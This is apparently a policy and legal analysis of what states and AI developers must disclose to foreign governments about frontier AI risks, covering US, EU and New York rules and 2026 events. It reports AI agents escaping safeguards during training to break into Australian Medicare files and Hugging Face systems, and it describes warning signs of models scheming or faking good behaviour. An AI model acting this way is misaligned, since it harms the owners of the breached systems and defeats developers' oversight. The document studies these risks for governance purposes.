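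The rule is weak because the developer alone decides what to remove and keeps the full text in its own files. The law gives no official a right to ask for that text. The attorney general can sue over violations, with penalties of up to $1 million each, and could presumably demand the text in a lawsuit. But the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect that the developer had used redactions to hide something. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should discourage a company from misdescribing what it removed, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

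Other information goes confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries cover the models that can fall outside the European reporting rule because nobody has sold them yet. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

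California's law counts the theft of model weights as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If criminals copied the weights of a model that could break into power grids but had not yet used it, the law would not require the developer to report the theft, while the European Code would require a report within five days. A foreign government would want to know about the theft before anyone was hurt, but California's law does not require the developer to tell even the host state's officials by then.

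The office may pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The list does not include foreign governments, so Mexico, for example, would have to ask the federal government, which would have the report only if California had sent it.

The law also does not treat a risk from lawful federal activity as catastrophic, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A confidentiality clause in a defence contract could therefore override the duty to publish without anyone having to assess whether the secrecy was necessary. The Aarhus committee rejected a similar argument from Ukraine.

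Employees can still report some of what developers redact. Developers may not stop staff responsible for critical safety risks from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. These staff may report the danger even if the company has redacted the passage that describes it from the public version.

### New York's change of course

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. That version let developers redact the safety protocols they published, but the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could have obtained a protocol on request, without suing, with only the redactions that federal law required.

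Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, a much shorter deadline than California's, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The access clause in the 2025 text is still a useful model for other legislatures because it separates the decision about what the public may read from the decision about what the authorities may read. California leaves both decisions to the company.

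### Source code in trade agreements

An affected state might try to bypass the state of origin by requiring the developer to disclose information as a condition of selling the model in its territory. Trade agreements limit this. Article 19.16 of the 2018 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars each country from demanding access to the source code of another party's software, or to algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, selling or using it. The trade agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom has a similar rule for source code, and the main Pacific trade pact, the CPTPP, has one for the source code of mass-market software.

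The North American clause makes an exception that lets regulators and courts require a company to preserve source code and make it available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", but they must protect it against unauthorised disclosure. The EU-UK agreement makes exceptions for courts, competition authorities and regulators protecting the public online, among others.

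These exceptions suit a regulator that already suspects something. They may not cover a standing rule that every developer must submit its code before release, since the North American exception depends on a specific inquiry. A country that wanted routine checks on AI models might therefore face a trade complaint, at least if it asked for code.

A government would rarely need to demand source code. It can ask for evaluation results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards without touching the clauses that protect source code. Whether those clauses cover model weights is debatable. No programmer wrote the weights, but a company could argue that they express an algorithm. An affected state trying to learn how dangerous a model is would do better to ask for test results or supervised access than for the code or the weights.

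Governments have also become less sure they want such clauses. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source-code rule in electronic commerce talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it needed room to regulate technology companies at home. The text that most participants settled on in 2024 left the rule out.

### Why a fact about risk can be a trade secret

A chemical company can usually tell people that its gas is poisonous without revealing how it makes the gas. With AI models, the danger is often harder to explain without revealing the methods, because the methods that make a model more capable also make it more dangerous.

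The Code of Practice lists developments that may change the risks from AI as a whole, and details of some of them would be useful to both regulators and competitors. One is a new architecture, the basic design of a model, that gets much more capability out of the same amount of computation. A regulator needs to know about it because dangerous abilities may then arrive sooner, and at smaller companies, but a rival would want the same description. The list also includes training techniques that make it easier to spread a training run over many sites. These techniques matter to a government trying to detect such runs, and learning them would save a competitor a great deal of research.

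To find out the worst that a model can do, evaluators use prompts, tools and extra training that draw out its full ability. To judge whether a low score is reassuring, a reader has to know how hard they tried. But a description of their methods could show competitors how to get more out of their own models and show criminals how to get past the safeguards.

Developers can often disclose a risk without revealing trade secrets. For example, "The model completed the attack in three runs out of ten" reveals nothing about how the developer trained it. The Rotterdam Convention lists facts that can never be confidential, but none of the AI laws does. California's comes closest because it requires developers to publish summaries of their assessments and the results, but its redaction clause also covers those summaries.

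Companies also have an incentive to claim secrecy too broadly. A bad result may hurt a developer's reputation or share price, but it should not legally count as a secret, because a competitor could not use it to build a better product. An outsider who cannot see the result cannot tell whether the claim of secrecy is valid.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

Like the neutral experts in the Industrial Accidents Convention, outside evaluators could solve part of this problem by reading the secret material and publishing a conclusion. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, said that such evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed days later that they should have editorial independence.

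The following month Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The talks concerned embedded evaluators, who work temporarily inside a company. The companies feared that these evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals, so they discussed having employees watch them at work and barring them from working at another developer at the same time. The two people said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, but one of the two said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

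Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. Its first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and the two were still working out the terms. If Faculty counts as new, Anthropic could block its reports.

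OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Readers can then learn that something is missing but not what kind of information it is, which is less than California's law requires of a developer's own publications. At least one existing contract, which Reuters saw, also bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A company with such a clause can block any passage that it calls confidential, so it doesn't need to approve the whole report.

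The concern about leaks is reasonable because evaluators move between companies and can't hand back what they've learned the way Ireland's lawyers returned their notes. But the restrictions on working for two developers at once already address that risk without affecting the report. Control over publication mainly protects a company from the people the evaluation is meant to inform.

Developers can also influence outside reports in ways that redactions don't show. Evaluators who depend on being invited back have a reason to be gentle, whatever their contracts allow. In the summer of 2026 two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report. The groups said that they had also edited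 its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but that apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They praised the access they eventually got, although they received the complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits. They also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected their decisions about drafting and redaction.

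Under the European Code, a company must include outside evaluators' reports in what it sends the AI Office and let the evaluators control publication, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations permit. The company could waive obligations owed to it, but the Code does not require this. In the United States, the accord that President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed in September 2026 includes independent evaluation but sets no terms for it. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter listing minimum conditions for such evaluation, including independent control of findings.

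### How much developers disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on what they make public. In the December 2025 edition the average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute and the effects of their models once people were using them.

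Part of the fall may be due to the researchers revising their criteria between editions. The range of scores is better evidence than the average. IBM discloses almost everything the researchers ask about, which shows that secrecy is to some extent a choice, although IBM's models are not at the frontier and it has less to lose. The index can't distinguish a fact that a company redacted from one that it never recorded, and it doesn't measure what regulators receive in confidence. The later edition predates California's law, so it shows what developers published when almost nobody in the United States could require them to.

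### Comparison with Article 14

| Rule | What the holder may remove | Duty to explain | Who has the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILC Articles, Article 14 | Information vital to national security or industrial secrets; information concerning intellectual property | None stated | The state of origin or the operator |
| EU Code, report to the AI Office | What national security laws require | None | The AI Office, apart from those passages |
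| EU Code, published summary | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards | None | The AI Office, with the same exception |
| California's SB 53, published documents | What is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with law | Yes, as far as the secret allows | The developer, for five years |
| OpenAI's stated practice for outside reports | Confidential information | Evaluators may disclose that it made major redactions | OpenAI and the evaluators |

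Of these laws, only California's requires developers to give reasons for what they withhold, and only the EU's gives a regulator a nearly complete copy. A law that did both would be much harder to abuse than either. The regulator could check each reason against the withheld passage, which nobody in California can routinely do, and the public would know what to ask about.

The AI rules have no equivalent of the remaining duty in Article 14. A Californian developer that redacts a test result must describe the redaction, but need not replace the figure with a range or a general statement of the danger. The European Code does not require this either. Such a requirement would matter most there for passages removed under national security law, because the AI Office has no other way to learn what they contain.

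What a state must tell its neighbours also depends on where the full text is kept. The state of origin must send the "available" information on which its assessment rests. If "available" covers whatever exists about the activity, the United States would have to obtain a Californian company's unredacted files. If it covers only what public authorities hold, as the MOX tribunal's comparison with another convention suggests, the American government could truthfully say it has only the redacted version. An EU member state that hosted a frontier developer could not say this so easily, because EU authorities in Brussels would already have the full report.

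## How governments and AI companies withheld information across borders in 2026

Several times in 2026, the American government or an American AI company kept a new model, or important facts about one, from other countries. As far as published accounts show, nobody mentioned the ILC Articles, the Espoo Convention or any similar duty. The governments denied access did not cite a right to information, and the American government did not rely on a secrecy exception. These events therefore show how a host state and its companies behave when no such duty binds them, but not how an exception would work in practice. The government used a legal order in only one case.

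| Dates in 2026 | What other states went without | Who withheld it | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 30 June | Use of Anthropic's two newest models | The US Commerce Department | Legal order to the company |
| September to October | Testing of new American models by AISI before release | The White House, and the companies that went along with it | Request |
| Still unpublished in mid-October | The American framework for releasing advanced models | The US government | Policy |
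| August to 10 September | News that an OpenAI agent had reached Australian government files | OpenAI | Company's own delay |

### The export order of June

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was on general sale with safeguards, while Mythos 5 lacked some of them and was available to a smaller group of customers. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told Anthropic by letter that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known use of American export controls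 on a particular frontier model.

The government did not publish the letter, and accounts of its reasons differ. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the order to an Amazon researcher who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help criminals carry out cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cites a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it. Other governments needed to know which account was right, because a flaw in a product sold worldwide also threatens their networks, while an intrusion at Anthropic would call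 for a different response.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analysed in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* on Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department can also tell a company, under the export regulations, that a particular export needs a licence because the item may reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

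The department had never used these powers in this way. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered model weights but not the models themselves. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. A bill to extend its powers to remote access was still before Congress. The provision on military intelligence is tied to specific countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's legal authority.

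On 26 June Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Four days later, after a review, the department lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The order had hurt relations with allies by then. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly told other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. Matthew Ferren, a former Pentagon official, thought allies would not build on American AI if Washington could cut them off without warning. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, he argued that the best response to models that find software flaws is to give them to as many defenders as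 possible, even if some criminals also get access. That argument is strong for defenders who can patch quickly but weaker for a hospital or small ministry that takes months to install an update, since an attacker with the same tool needs only days.

The order withheld a product, and no foreign government is known to have asked for information about the product's risks. But while the order was in force, a foreign institute could not test the models for those risks. The order might also have restricted information directly, because American law defines controlled "technology" to include information necessary to use a controlled item. A report explaining how to get around a model's safeguards could fall within that definition, though a test score alone probably would not.

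The order's value to the United States in a dispute would depend on the treaty. Generally, a state can't excuse a breach of a treaty by pointing to its own law. Article 2(8) of the Espoo Convention is an exception because it lets national law decide what a state may withhold, and an export regulation might well qualify. Under Article 14 of the ILC Articles, the United States would have to show that the information was vital to its security. An order aimed at Chinese and Russian intelligence services would be a poor argument for refusing to inform Canada, and a reviewer would want to know why the department dropped the restriction after 18 days.

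### The White House request of September

Leading developers have voluntarily let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test models before release. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

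Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1. It announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to extend access to international partners. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. On 22 September Anthropic also launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover these models too, but neither company had confirmed this when he wrote.

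A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The first was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. The second was that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The first reason is about security, and it might justify a short delay even under a strict test. But a delay also shifts risk to the ally, because if a model can find unknown flaws in software that both countries use, British systems stay exposed every week that only the Americans can look for them. British officials can use such models well, since two government pilots found more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities with the help of frontier AI. The second reason, the company's nationality, is unrelated to secrecy. It explains why the United States can control a model, but it doesn't show that British testing would do any harm.

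The request mattered most for models with restricted access, such as Mythos 5.1, which AISI could not get as an ordinary customer. Once a company puts a model on general sale, AISI can buy access and test it, but only with the public safeguards in place and too late to warn anyone before release.

According to some reports, the White House ordered the companies to stop, but most describe a request, and none identifies a law behind it. The companies could therefore have refused. Anthropic had particular reason not to, because three months earlier the government had shut off its two newest models with a single letter. A company in that position may treat a request as an order, and an affected state can't easily tell whether government policy or a company's caution is responsible.

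### The reversal in October

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again give AISI early access without trouble from Washington (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed the next day that AISI would be able to test the latest models. The newspaper credited his lobbying, while Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that the restored access covers Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Britain could reasonably call itself a state of origin for some of DeepMind's work, which makes an American veto over British tests harder to justify.

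Neither government appears to have published any terms. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". On 24 October his government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money will pay for more capable testing, but AISI still needs the consent of American companies, and apparently of the White House, to test a model before its release.

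Britain recovered its access because it had things to offer, including a close alliance and a well-funded institute whose findings are useful to the Americans. A country with neither would have had no legal right to rely on.

### The unpublished release framework

In June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI companies on releasing frontier models. On 26 June another developer said it had shown its new models to the government in advance and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. It called this a temporary step while the administration worked out a repeatable process.

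By October that process existed in some form, but the administration had not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system and lists several things outsiders didn't know on 13 October, including which models the framework covered, who had access to the text, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The programme that gives selected companies early access to models is just as unclear, as the title of The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests.

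The reversal shows that the administration will let at least one foreign institute test new models, but not whether the framework makes an exception for Britain, lets officials decide each time, or doesn't cover foreign governments. Canada or Japan can't infer from AISI's access that their own institutes would get the same treatment.

A state that relies on the Espoo Convention to withhold information has to name a legal basis, which it could hardly do with an unpublished rule that it wants to keep secret. In Djibouti v. France, the ICJ expected France to do more than cite a provision. Outside such treaties, the secrecy of the framework helps the government, because a company that doesn't know where the limit lies will probably share less than the rule allows, without the government having to refuse anyone.

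### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government on 10 September. The agent had got past safeguards during training. The site held government health statistics, according to The Straits Times.

OpenAI was not withholding information before August, because it had failed to notice what its agent was doing. Once it found out, it delayed informing Australia for at least ten days and possibly as many as 40, depending on when in August it made the discovery. Australian officials could have used that time to close the gap in the portal and save the access logs, which many systems delete after a few weeks. If the files contained personal data, they could also have warned the people concerned. A company has good reason to check the facts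 before reporting a break-in by its own model, but it can send a provisional warning while it checks. The European Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

Because Australia could not ask about an intrusion it had not detected, OpenAI could withhold the information by saying nothing, without claiming a trade secret or invoking national security. Article 11 of the ILC Articles would not have helped either, because it lets a state demand information only if it already suspects a risk.

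The United States probably did not owe Australia notice either. In Corfu Channel, the duty to warn depended on Albania's knowledge of the mines. If the American government knew nothing until OpenAI went public or told Australia, it had nothing to pass on. Article 17 of the ILC Articles requires immediate notice of an emergency, but the Articles cover only harm through physical consequences, and copying files has none. Reading health statistics would also be hard to describe as significant harm.

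Other rules fit these events more closely but require little. The United States and Australia are both parties to the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime. Under Article 26, a party may, but need not, send another party information from its own investigations without waiting for a request. The convention also lets states refuse legal assistance that would prejudice their security or other essential interests. UN members have endorsed a norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by computer. The norm is not binding, and it too applies only when the government knows of the acts.

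Australia would have a stronger complaint about prevention than about notice. The customary duty to prevent harm includes supervising private operators, and a state that hosts companies running autonomous agents could be expected to make them report break-ins quickly. California's frontier model law might have required a report to the state's emergency office, but only if the episode counted as a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. That office has no express power to inform the Australian government. On 9 October, a month after Australia heard about the break-in, a new federal task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If those reports go to the federal government, it will be much harder for it to claim that it did not know about a future incident.

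There may be other cases. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the summer's attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The count comes from a party to the lawsuit, and IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* does not break it down by country. Foreign governments might learn from the court filings whether any of the 80 affected their systems, though a lawsuit is not the usual way for states to receive such warnings.

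Existing networks for sharing information between governments would not have helped, because the company had the information. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether they have emergency response teams in international networks, have signed agreements to share AI risk information, and have issued joint warnings or held joint exercises. Australia and the United States belong to the same network of response teams and have published joint guidance on AI security. A country can score well on all of this and still hear nothing from a company, because the measures assess links between governments. Australia could require any company whose agent enters an Australian system to report it within days, and could enforce the rule against a company that sells in Australia, wherever the agent was running.

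### The European Commission and the US-China channel

The European Commission can request information directly from AI developers, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce those requests. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for the documentation the Act requires and for anything else it needs to check compliance. It must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. The fine for refusing or giving misleading answers can reach 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

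This gives a foreign authority a legal right to answers from an American developer, which Britain and Australia lacked in the events above. It is narrower than a right to be warned, because the Commission has to know enough to ask the question. The request also has to concern compliance with the Act, so a model that a company has never offered in Europe may be out of reach. If the American government sent a developer a letter like the one in June and applied it to technical information, the developer would risk an American penalty for answering the Commission and a European fine for refusing, and the Act does not settle that conflict.

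After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the American government announced a planned channel between the two governments for AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue on advanced AI. The two rivals are unlikely to share test results or open their laboratories to each other, but a warning about an event in progress is easier to send. India, for example, kept passing flood warnings to Pakistan after suspending their river treaty.

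The channel's usefulness will depend on what the two governments count as an incident. If they follow the 1986 nuclear accident convention, they will probably leave out military and intelligence systems, the systems each side worries about most. They also can't report incidents they don't know about. On the Medicare timeline, even a government that wanted to warn its rival at once could have been two months late.

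### Tiers of sharing among testing institutes

National testing institutes could share more than governments do through emergency channels, because their staff understand the material and many of them already work together. In November 2024 several countries launched an international network of AI safety institutes, including AISI and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed rules for what those two institutes should share with the rest of the network.

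When information would be useful to share, she asks whether it contains a company's proprietary information and whether a leak could advance AI research or create security risks. If both answers are no, the institute shares it by default. If either is yes, the institute keeps it from the network but may still give it to a trusted ally. Unclear cases are decided individually.

| Tier | Examples | Main reason |
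|---|---|---|
| Shared by default | Standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident; lessons on running an institute | Leaks would do little damage, and other institutes could do better work |
| Case by case | Unfinished safety research; forecasts of future capabilities; detailed evaluation methods; test results after a model's release | The risk depends on the level of detail |
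| Close partners only, if anyone | Test results before release; access to unreleased models; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; model weights and training secrets | Leaks would help rivals or thieves, and companies might stop cooperating |

Thurnherr thinks sharing benefits the two leading institutes. Common standards give developers less reason to move to the most lenient country, and openness makes other governments more willing to cooperate later. The main risk is losing the companies' trust. AISI depends on voluntary access, so a developer that sees its results circulating abroad can stop sending models. She notes that this concern would shrink if institutes gained the power to compel disclosure.

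Her top tier contains the information that a threatened state would want most. A foreign institute can usually test a model once it is on sale, but before release only the developer and a few testers know what it can do. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) therefore proposes that institutes warn each other earlier, by breaking each dangerous capability into the simpler abilities that lead up to it. For a model that schemes against its developers, an early sign would be reasoning about the fact that others can affect it, and a later one would be faking good behaviour. Developers would tell their national institute when a sign appeared, and the institute would alert the others if they could keep the information secure.

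Two methods for sharing secret information come from intelligence services. A release marking on a document names the foreign partners who may see it. A "tearline" separates the part of a secret report that partners can act on from the sources and methods behind it. Institutes could also build on the EU's existing agreements with the United States and Britain to protect each other's classified information.

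The tearline is the best answer to the conflict between the two proposals. An institute could warn its partners that a model due for release next month can break into a common type of server, and tell them to update their systems, without explaining how testers got the model to do it. This is close to the remaining duty in Article 14 of the ILC Articles. On 22 October, governments and companies worldwide took websites offline after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web. Defenders in every country needed that warning at the same time, whether or not their governments were close to Washington.

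Fear of leaks is a reasonable ground for caution, although the secrets may not be very safe with the companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, said in October that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. Companies also choose to share secret material with some outsiders. In November OpenAI said it would give four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, access that could include source code, training data and unfinished models. A government institute differs from these evaluators because it belongs to a state that might regulate the company or use what it learns for its own intelligence work. That may justify stricter terms, but it does not justify giving a government nothing.

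The events of 2026 also showed how fragile the top tier is. In 2024 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with its American counterpart under an agreement between them. In 2026 the White House wanted its own tests done first, and Britain, one of the United States' closest partners, lost access to new models for several weeks. Thurnherr had warned that the two institutes might lose their information advantage. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to draw up common global standards for frontier AI, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Standards belong in the tier that institutes would share by default, so even if he fully succeeds, no country would gain a right to test a model.

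Both proposals sort information by its sensitivity and recipients by how far the sender trusts them. Under the ILC Articles, who must be informed depends on who might be harmed. Australia was entitled to hear about the Medicare files because they were Australian, regardless of how close its institute was to the American one. Yet a detailed report of that break-in might have gone into the top tier because it could reveal weaknesses in OpenAI's security. An additional rule would fix this by requiring an institute that learns of a break-in to tell the affected country which systems the model entered, when it happened and what the model reached, whatever tier the information falls in, while leaving out how the model escaped.

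## What a state could withhold about a frontier AI training run

If a government asked for information about an AI model under the ILC Articles, the state of origin could answer that the Articles do not cover AI, much as the United Kingdom told Ireland that their treaty did not cover sales figures.

### Do the ILC Articles cover AI?

The Articles apply to activities that risk significant harm in another state through their "physical consequences". The International Law Commission chose this wording mainly to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policy. Under its commentary, the activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must follow from that quality through the laws of nature, not from "an intervening policy decision". In the commentary's example of a weapons stockpile, the Articles cover the risk that the weapons will explode by accident but not the risk that a government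 will use them in a war.

Much of the harm people fear from AI is more like the war than the explosion. If a terrorist group used a model to design a pathogen, the group's decision would come between the training run and the deaths. A terrorist's choice is not a "policy decision" in the ordinary sense, but the stockpile example suggests the Commission meant to leave out deliberate use generally. Other harms are not physical. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. Tran also imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. The chatbot's bad advice could injure patients, but only because a second company chose to use the model that way.

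The case for including AI is stronger for accidents. If an AI agent broke into a foreign power grid during its training without being told to, and patients died in the blackout, the case would resemble the exploding stockpile because nobody decided to cause the harm. An agent could plausibly reach outside systems during training, as the Medicare break-in showed. A reluctant government would reply that software has no physical quality. This is the weakest point in the case for inclusion, because although a training run takes place in a building full of chips and its signals reach real machines, the danger comes from what the model has learned and not from heat or electricity. Still, the Commission's stated purpose was to exclude economic policy, and an agent that shuts down a foreign power station has little to do with that.

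The Articles cover even a low probability of disastrous harm, so a government could not avoid them merely by objecting that such accidents are unlikely. The Commission judged risk by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so the developer's own confidence is not decisive. An activity that seemed harmless at first also comes under the Articles if later knowledge reveals a danger, which could happen during a training run if early tests went badly.

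The Articles plausibly cover accidents in which a model causes physical damage abroad. They probably do not cover deliberate misuse, and they do not cover defamation or stolen files.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already imposes a broader duty on states, to regulate AI in order to reduce the risk of human extinction. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse a state from acting against a grave threat. This argument does not need a physical link or an estimate of the probability of harm. However, lawyers still disagree about what the precautionary principle requires, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, and human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction. A duty to regulate does not oblige a state to inform other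 governments, but a state that has to regulate a training run has to find out about it, and could then no longer claim that it had nothing to tell them.

Tran's arguments support both sides. She argues that no single state could deal with a catastrophe caused by AI, which is a good reason to warn others in advance. She also stresses that responsibility for AI harm is spread over many companies and countries, which makes it harder to show the specific connection that the Commission required.

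States could settle whether the rules cover large training runs by agreeing that they do. The Commission left lists of dangerous activities out of the Articles because technology would soon make them outdated, but noted that states are free to include such lists in their own agreements.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company plans a training run of about 3 × 10^27 operations, some 30 times California's threshold, and expects it to take four months. The state that hosts the company, known as the state of origin, belongs to an agreement whose members must notify each other of runs above 10^27 operations. The agreement copies the procedures and the secrecy exception of the ILC Articles. The state of origin must notify two other members, a close ally and a military rival.

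The table gives the government's best argument for withholding each item and what it would still have to disclose. The last column is an interpretation of Article 14, because the Commission gave only two examples of the minimum a state must disclose.

| Item | Best security claim | Best industrial-secret or intellectual property claim | What the state still owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and date | A rival could time a theft or sabotage | Competitors would learn the release schedule | That a run is planned, and roughly when it starts |
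| Training compute | It shows how much computing power the country can use | Competitors could estimate the company's costs | A range, such as 10^27 to 10^28 operations |
| Developer | The company also works for the defence ministry | A contract forbids naming the customer | The company's name, or the authority answerable for the run |
| Architecture and training method | A rival could build an equal model | It is the company's most valuable know-how | Features that change the risk |
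| Training data | Some of it is classified | The selection is a trade secret, and others own the copyright | Whether it includes dangerous material, such as work on pathogens |
| Weights | Anyone who has them can run the model | They are the company's main asset | No part of the weights |
| Dangerous-capability results | They show what the state could attack | Scores and test methods help competitors | The type, extent and rough probability of harm |
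| Safeguards | Attackers could learn to evade them | The methods are proprietary | What they should prevent, and how well they did in tests |
| Security measures | Thieves could use the description | Suppliers' designs are confidential | The standard applied, and who checked it |
| Incidents | Reports show weaknesses before anyone has fixed them | Reports describe internal systems | What happened, what it reached and how to respond |
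| Emergency contacts | Foreign spies could target the officials | None | An office that answers at any hour |

A government can't describe the risk of a training run without admitting that the run exists, so it has to disclose that much. The run would also be hard to hide. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that large training runs draw a lot of power for long periods, and that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. But power readings alone don't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, so a run in a general-purpose computing centre might go unnoticed. The exact date matters little to the other states, as long as the notice arrives early enough for them to reply. The company would probably resent waiting up to six months for their replies more than the disclosure itself.

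A range for the training compute reveals little, because everyone already knows from the agreement's threshold that the figure is above 10^27. Compute is also safer to disclose than test results, so a reluctant government might offer the compute figure instead. Ansari explains why it would be a poor substitute. A company can improve a finished model with further training that typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. It can also train a large model that it never releases, and use that model to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold. The compute figure can therefore show that a run deserves attention, but it does not measure how dangerous the model is.

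The developer's name is rarely secret, since the few companies that can afford a frontier training run are well known. A state has a stronger case for withholding the name of a secret military laboratory, but it could name the ministry in charge instead, because other states mainly need someone who will answer questions and take responsibility.

The government should mostly be allowed to withhold the architecture and training methods, because other states can judge the danger without a full description. They do need to know about features that change the risk. For example, the government should say whether the model will be able to use the internet during training and whether a new method makes it much more capable than its compute suggests. It can say both without explaining how the method works.

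The same distinction applies to training data. The company could keep its selection of texts secret and still let the government say whether the texts included virology papers. If some of the data came from intelligence files, the government could withhold that fact and still state which dangerous subjects the data covered.

No state has a good argument for receiving the model's weights, because supervised testing would serve it equally well. A state's claim that the weights are secret fails only if the company has published them itself.

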